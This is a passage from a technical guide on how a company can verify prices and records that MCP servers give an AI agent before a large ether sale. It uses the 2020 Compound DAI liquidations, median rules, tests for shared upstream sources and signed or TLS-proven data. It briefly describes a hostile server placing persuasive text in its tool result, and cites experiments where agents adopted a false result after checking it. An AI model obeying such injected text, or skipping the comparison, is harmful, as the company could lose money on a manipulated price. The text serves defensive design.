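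A quarterly statistic needs a different limit. Suppose an agency publishes economic growth for July to September on 30 October, and the next quarter's figure on 29 January. On 28 January, the newest figure is for a quarter that ended 120 days earlier. A limit of 120 days from the end of the quarter would accept this figure until the new one appears and reject it afterwards. The same limit for ether would let the agent sell in June at a price from February. If the agency revises its figures between releases, the client should also require the publication date and check for a later version.

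Data too old for a decision may still be useful to a reader. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, lets software display an expired copy as "last known" but forbids presenting it as currently valid. The agent could likewise tell the employee that ether cost $2,700 at noon yesterday, while the host blocks the use of that price for a sale.

These rules protect the company from delays and careless caching, but they depend on an accurate observation time. A dishonest operator can put today's time on yesterday's price, and an honest one may mistakenly record when the server fetched the price instead of when the exchange observed it. An exchange that signs its prices should therefore sign the observation time with them.

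## Checking one server's answer against other sources

A price can be recent, signed by the exchange and passed on unaltered, yet still differ from what the rest of the market is paying. Agents can guard against this with cross-verification, which means comparing a server's answer with independent sources before acting on it. A case from 2020, four years before MCP was released, shows how a weak comparison can fail.

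### The Compound liquidations of November 2020

Compound is a platform for borrowing cryptocurrency, where borrowers must deposit collateral worth more than their loan. If the loan becomes too large relative to the collateral, anyone may repay part of it and take collateral worth slightly more than they repaid. This is called a liquidation. In 2020 many users had borrowed DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at one dollar.

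Mason reports in *Mass Liquidations On Compound Have Turned Attention To Chainlink As Critical Tool* that bitcoin and ether fell by more than 10% on 26 November and that investors fled to currencies like DAI. The price of DAI rose to $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, reports that the spike lasted about 20 minutes and that Compound's price feed briefly showed $1.23. Compound's software then valued a debt of 1,000 DAI at $1,230, and some loans no longer had enough collateral.

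The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) counted $88.4 million of liquidated collateral in blockchain records and rejected a tracker's figure of $103 million. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said the liquidations affected 124 users. The liquidations also paid off debts, so most of the $88.4 million was not a loss. Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), a proposal that the platform's voters approved, put the repaid debt at 85,222,475 DAI and refunded the 8% liquidation penalty, about 6.8 million DAI.

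The refund did not cover the effect of the inflated price. With DAI priced at $1.23, a borrower with ether as collateral gave up about $1.33 of ether for each DAI repaid (1.23 × 1.08). If DAI was really worth a dollar, the borrower lost 33 cents and got 8 back. Borrowers whose collateral was also DAI lost only the penalty, because the inflated price applied equally to the debt and the collateral. The largest liquidation was of this kind and, according to Mason, repaid 46.2 million DAI and took 49.8 million. Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets*, valued the collateral at $50.5 million, which made this the largest liquidation in their data on two lending platforms from 2018 to 2022.

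### Why Compound's check did not prevent the losses

Compound already compared its prices with a second source. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security company that audited the price feed that July, described a single reporter whose prices had to stay close to an average from Uniswap, an automated exchange. The reporter was Coinbase Pro, and Leshner said its prices could differ from the Uniswap average by up to 20%.

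DAI also rose on Uniswap, as the economist Zhiguo He noted in a comment published with Lehar and Parlour's paper. But the 20% band was so wide that the check would have given little protection even if DAI's price there had not moved. With a Uniswap average of $1.00, Compound would have accepted any price up to $1.20, and the average had to rise only to about $1.025 for the feed to accept $1.23. Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, argued that the check had rejected the most extreme prices, which would explain why the feed showed $1.23 when Coinbase Pro reached $1.30.

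Other exchanges, including Kraken and Bitfinex, reported fairly stable prices that would not have triggered the liquidations. Compound had previously planned to use several reporters, and *A First Look into DeFi Oracles* (2020) describes a design that took the median of their prices before comparing it with a reference price. The feed that OpenZeppelin audited no longer used the median.

### The median rule

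The median is the middle value when the quotes are in order. Suppose the company in the ether example asks five independent sources for the price of one ETH, whose true price is about $3,000. The table shows what happens when two sources report false prices, and when a third false quote of $2,705 replaces the honest $2,998. Losses are measured against selling 100 ETH at $3,000.

| False quotes | Honest quotes | Median | Loss at the median | Average | Loss at the average |
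|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,690 and 2,700 | 2,998, 3,000 and 3,004 | 2,998 | $200 | 2,878.40 | $12,160 |
| 2,690, 2,700 and 2,705 | 3,000 and 3,004 | 2,705 | $29,500 | 2,819.80 | $18,020 |

If two of five quotes are false, the median still lies within the range of the honest ones. For the median to be lower than every honest quote, it and the two quotes below it would all have to be false, but only two quotes are. The same argument shows that the median can't be higher than every honest quote. In general, the median of 2*f* + 1 quotes stays within the honest range if at most *f* of them are false.

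*CroCoDai* (2023) proposes a cryptocurrency that runs on several blockchains. It proves that, for price feeds with random errors, the probability that the median is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially as that amount grows, provided fewer than half of the feeds are corrupt.

The protection disappears once half of the sources are wrong. In the table's second row, the median is even worse than the average. With an even number of quotes, the median is halfway between the middle two, so two false quotes out of four can shift it. If Compound had used Coinbase Pro, Uniswap, Kraken and Bitfinex, with two quoting $1.30 and two quoting $1.00, the median would have been $1.15.

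Missing replies also weaken the rule. If two of the three honest sources in the first row fail to answer, the company is left with quotes of 2,690, 2,700 and one honest price, and the median is 2,700. An attacker who can't falsify a third source may therefore try to block two honest ones.

The median works only for values that have an order. For other values, such as an airport gate, the company can instead accept an answer only if more than half of all the sources it asked gave that answer.

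### Five servers with one upstream source

Suppose five price servers have different providers but all take their prices from the same exchange. If the exchange mistakenly reports 2,700, all five servers will return 2,700, and the median will also be 2,700. Because the servers share a source, comparing their answers won't reveal the exchange's error.

If five independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, three or more will be wrong at once in only about 0.12% of cases. If all five depend on one exchange that is wrong 5% of the time, their median is wrong in 5% of cases, about 43 times as often. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows how much the median's benefit depends on the sources being independent.

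Servers can share other weaknesses. One company may operate several of them under different names, or host servers for several providers. The access token that GitGuardian obtained at Smithery in 2025 would have let an attacker alter thousands of servers. Paying providers to agree with each other can also make them less independent. *SoK* warns about systems that penalise participants for departing from the consensus price, because participants then profit from predicting what the others will report, even if those reports are wrong.

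The company can start by asking each provider which upstream source it uses, and then test the answer. Agreement on the price is weak evidence of a shared source, because honest exchanges normally agree closely. Small shared errors are more revealing. In this invented example, the company compares three servers with a separate reference price at the same moments:

| Time | Server A | Server B | Server C |
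|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $3.10 too high | $3.10 too high | $1.20 too low |
| 9:05 | $4.75 too low | $4.75 too low | $0.40 too high |
| 9:10 | $6.20 too high | $6.20 too high | $2.05 too low |

Servers A and B almost certainly share a source. The company can also check for shared sources when an exchange goes offline, since every server that relies only on that exchange should stop updating or report an error. Comparing the servers' prices for a rarely traded currency also helps, because exchanges differ more on those prices.

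These tests can reveal a shared source but cannot prove that two servers are independent. A dishonest operator can hide a shared source by adding small random differences, and an honest one may switch to another exchange the next day. The company should repeat the tests and count each upstream source once, however many servers carry it. It should also make the comparison itself rather than rely on a server that advertises "the median of five exchanges", because the operator can return any number.

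### Tolerance bands and when to stop

Honest sources can report different prices. One server may report the latest trade and another the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' offers, or one may have observed the price ten seconds earlier. Before comparing quotes, the company has to check that they refer to the same currency, the same kind of price and nearly the same time. If a server openly reports a 24-hour average, its figure can differ from the latest price without being wrong.

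The company then needs a tolerance band, the largest difference it will accept. If it sells at one server's price whenever that price is within the band, the server's operator can understate the price by almost the full width of the band. On a $300,000 sale, a 1% band would allow a loss of up to $3,000, and a 20% band like Compound's would allow up to $60,000. Selling at the median leaves a single dishonest operator much less to gain, because one false quote can move the median only as far as the next honest quote.

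A band that is too narrow blocks honest sales. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) compared a year of Chainlink prices for DAI and two other dollar-linked currencies. Chainlink is a service that combines price data from several sources. The three prices were within 5% of each other in 99.97% of about 2.37 million blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, so a 5% band would have raised an alarm for only two or three hours that year. This is only a rough guide to the right band for ether, because the study compared different currencies on one service rather than one currency across several sources.

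The same data suggest that combining sources would have helped Compound. The largest difference in the year, which included 26 November 2020, was 11.1%, so Chainlink's price for DAI rose much less that day than Coinbase Pro's. Compound's documentation describes a later version of its feed that takes prices from Chainlink and still checks them against Uniswap.

A median alone gives no warning when sources disagree. *ACon²* (2022) combines sources into a price range and reports "no consensus" when they differ too much. Its designers tested it on data from April 2022, when an attacker manipulated the price of a currency called INV and stole about $15.6 million from the lending platform Inverse Finance. Just after the manipulation, traders' responses made the sources' prices diverge. ACon² reported no consensus, while the median still produced an ordinary-looking price. Such a warning helps only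 if the system checks for it before acting. In this case, the warning came one step after the manipulation, and according to *SoK* the attacker borrowed against the inflated currency only one block later.

For the ether sale, a workable rule might be:

1. Ask all five sources at the same time and discard any price whose observation time is too old.
2. Calculate the median of the remaining prices.
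3. Continue only if at least three prices are within 1% of the median, and use the median as the sale price.
4. Otherwise, stop the sale and show the employee every quote with its source and time.

If no more than two sources are false, at least one of the three agreeing prices must be genuine, so the median is within about 1% of a genuine quote. The rule also works when some sources don't reply. If the only replies are two false quotes near 2,700 and one genuine quote of 3,000, only two prices agree, and the sale stops. The rule fails if three false sources agree, as in the second row of the earlier table.

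When the agent stops, it should not fall back on the last accepted price. Compound's earlier design did this, keeping the old price when a new one fell outside the band. That might be harmless in a calm market, but in a crash the company would be negotiating with an outdated price. The employee should look up the price on an exchange's own website, since asking the agent again may produce the same conflict.

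### Cost and delay

Querying five providers costs more than querying one, and it shows all five what the company is interested in. The delay can be small, because the client can send the requests together and continue as soon as three fresh prices agree. A few dollars for extra data would be a minor expense on a $300,000 sale, but one source is enough for a casual question about the price.

Some methods add delay on purpose. MakerDAO, the system behind DAI, waits before accepting a new price so that people have time to notice a corrupt feed, according to *CroCoDai*. Compound averaged Uniswap prices over time for a similar reason. OpenZeppelin noted that a longer period makes the average more expensive to manipulate but less up to date. A company selling ether within seconds can use such an average to spot an absurd quote, but it should not sell at the average.

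### Proving where a price came from

The company could also demand proof that a price came from a particular exchange, most simply the exchange's own signature. OpenZeppelin explains that in Compound's feed, sources signed their prices and anyone could deliver them to the blockchain. If a price server changed 3,000 to 2,700, the company could detect the change by checking the signature.

Checking a signature takes very little time, but the exchange has to sign its prices, protect its private key and tell customers when that key changes. The price server's operator can also choose which signed prices to pass on. If five exchanges sign their prices, a dishonest operator can deliver only the lowest.

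Most websites do not sign their data, and an ordinary TLS connection leaves no proof that a third party can check. Once the connection is open, both ends hold the same secret keys. The price server could therefore write a false reply, encrypt it with those keys and present it as the exchange's. DECO, a protocol from researchers at Cornell, and TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevent this by adding a verifier to the connection. The verifier could be the company itself:

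1. The price server connects to the exchange's website, and the verifier helps to set up the connection. Each holds only part of the secret that authenticates messages.
2. They prepare the request together without revealing their parts to each other. The exchange sees an ordinary visitor and does not have to change anything.
3. When the exchange replies, the price server commits to the encrypted reply before it learns enough of the secret to forge one.
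4. The price server reveals the price and proves that it was in the reply. It can keep other details hidden, such as its account key.

This joint calculation needs far more computing and network traffic than ordinary TLS, and can add seconds to a request. This overhead may be acceptable before a large sale but is impractical for a constant stream of prices. The verifier must also take part while the connection is open, so nobody can create a proof later for an old reply. If the company uses an outside notary as the verifier, it has to trust the notary not to help the price server cheat.

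A signature or a TLS-based proof would have confirmed that the $1.30 price came from Coinbase Pro, but would not have shown that DAI was trading near a dollar elsewhere. A website can also make a mistake or show different prices to different visitors. Proof of origin is most useful combined with the median, because the company can then get signed prices from five exchanges through a single server without trusting its operator to report them correctly. The company must name the five exchanges in advance and record any price it doesn't receive as missing, so that the operator can't select only the exchanges whose prices suit them.

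### Leaving the comparison to the model

Experiments give little support for relying on the easiest way to compare sources, which is to connect several servers and instruct the model to check them against each other. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to resolve conflicts with further tool calls helped only a little. In Tao and Yin's experiments, agents sometimes checked a false result and still adopted it.

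In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) studied a different conflict, between current and outdated versions of an organisation's own documents. They compared fixed rules that gave the model only approved, current versions with a keyword search that could also return old ones. Answers passed 97% of the time with the fixed rules and 90–93% with the search, a difference of only one or two answers across 30 questions. Some of the search's failures occurred because it didn't find the right document at all. The fixed rules also needed only about a third as much input text.

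A second test by Sulpovar and colleagues is stronger evidence that fixed rules have the advantage of giving the same result every time. The researchers repeated 50 identical queries on a collection of 1,060 documents. A search by similarity of meaning, with realistic settings, returned different sets of documents for 80% of the queries. The fixed rules and the keyword search each returned the same set every time. If an agent's choice of sources varies like this, an auditor may be unable to reconstruct why the agent accepted a price.

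None of these experiments tested an agent with five independent price servers, two of them dishonest. A current model would probably calculate the median of five numbers correctly if asked. But it might skip the comparison, query only two servers, or accept one server's explanation of why the others are wrong. A hostile server can put such an explanation in its tool result, which the model reads alongside the honest quotes.

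Ordinary code in the host avoids these problems if it sends the five requests, extracts the numbers, applies the rule and passes only the accepted price to the model. Text from the servers then can't influence the calculation. The host should also block any call to the selling tool with a price below the accepted price minus a small margin, because the model could still use an older price from its context.

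The NSA recommends filtering each tool's output before the next step, using measures such as length limits, keyword scans and application-specific rules. One such rule could compare a price from one server with the price from another, although the guidance does not discuss comparing servers.

Code is less suitable for comparing answers written in prose, because two news reports may describe the same event in different words or use the same word for different things. A model can extract the date, amount and unit from each report, and code can then compare these values. The model should preferably read one report at a time, so that hostile text in one cannot affect how it reads another. It may still misread a report, so for a high-stakes decision the employee should see the original passages too.

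### Private data with one source

No public exchange can confirm a company's customer records or its balance with a custody firm. Sending the question to several outside servers would also expose private data. The NSA advises organisations to prefer a local server for such data.

A company can often check an MCP server's answer by getting the same records from the upstream source another way. If the server reports that a custody firm holds 100 ETH for the company, an employee can log in to the firm's website directly, or the host can query the firm's own interface without going through that server. Comparing the answers can expose a server that alters the records, but it doesn't protect against errors in the records themselves.

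The company can also check the data against other records. If it held 120 ETH last month, deposited 10 and withdrew 30, the balance should be 100, apart from fees. It can look up the balance on the public Ethereum blockchain if the custody firm keeps the company's ether at a separate address. If the firm pools its customers' ether, the blockchain shows only the total.

For documents, the company can keep a history that reveals later changes. In ContextNest, each version's record includes a hash that also depends on the previous version, so a checker with a trusted copy of a later hash can detect changes to an old version. An agent's log also records which version it used. The hashes cannot show that the first version was correct, and an authorised employee can still approve a false version.

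If the company can't get the same data another way or compare it with a related record, it has to limit what the agent may do based on one server's answer. For example, the agent could draft a payment using a supplier's bank details but not send it until an employee has confirmed the details by calling a phone number the company already had on file.
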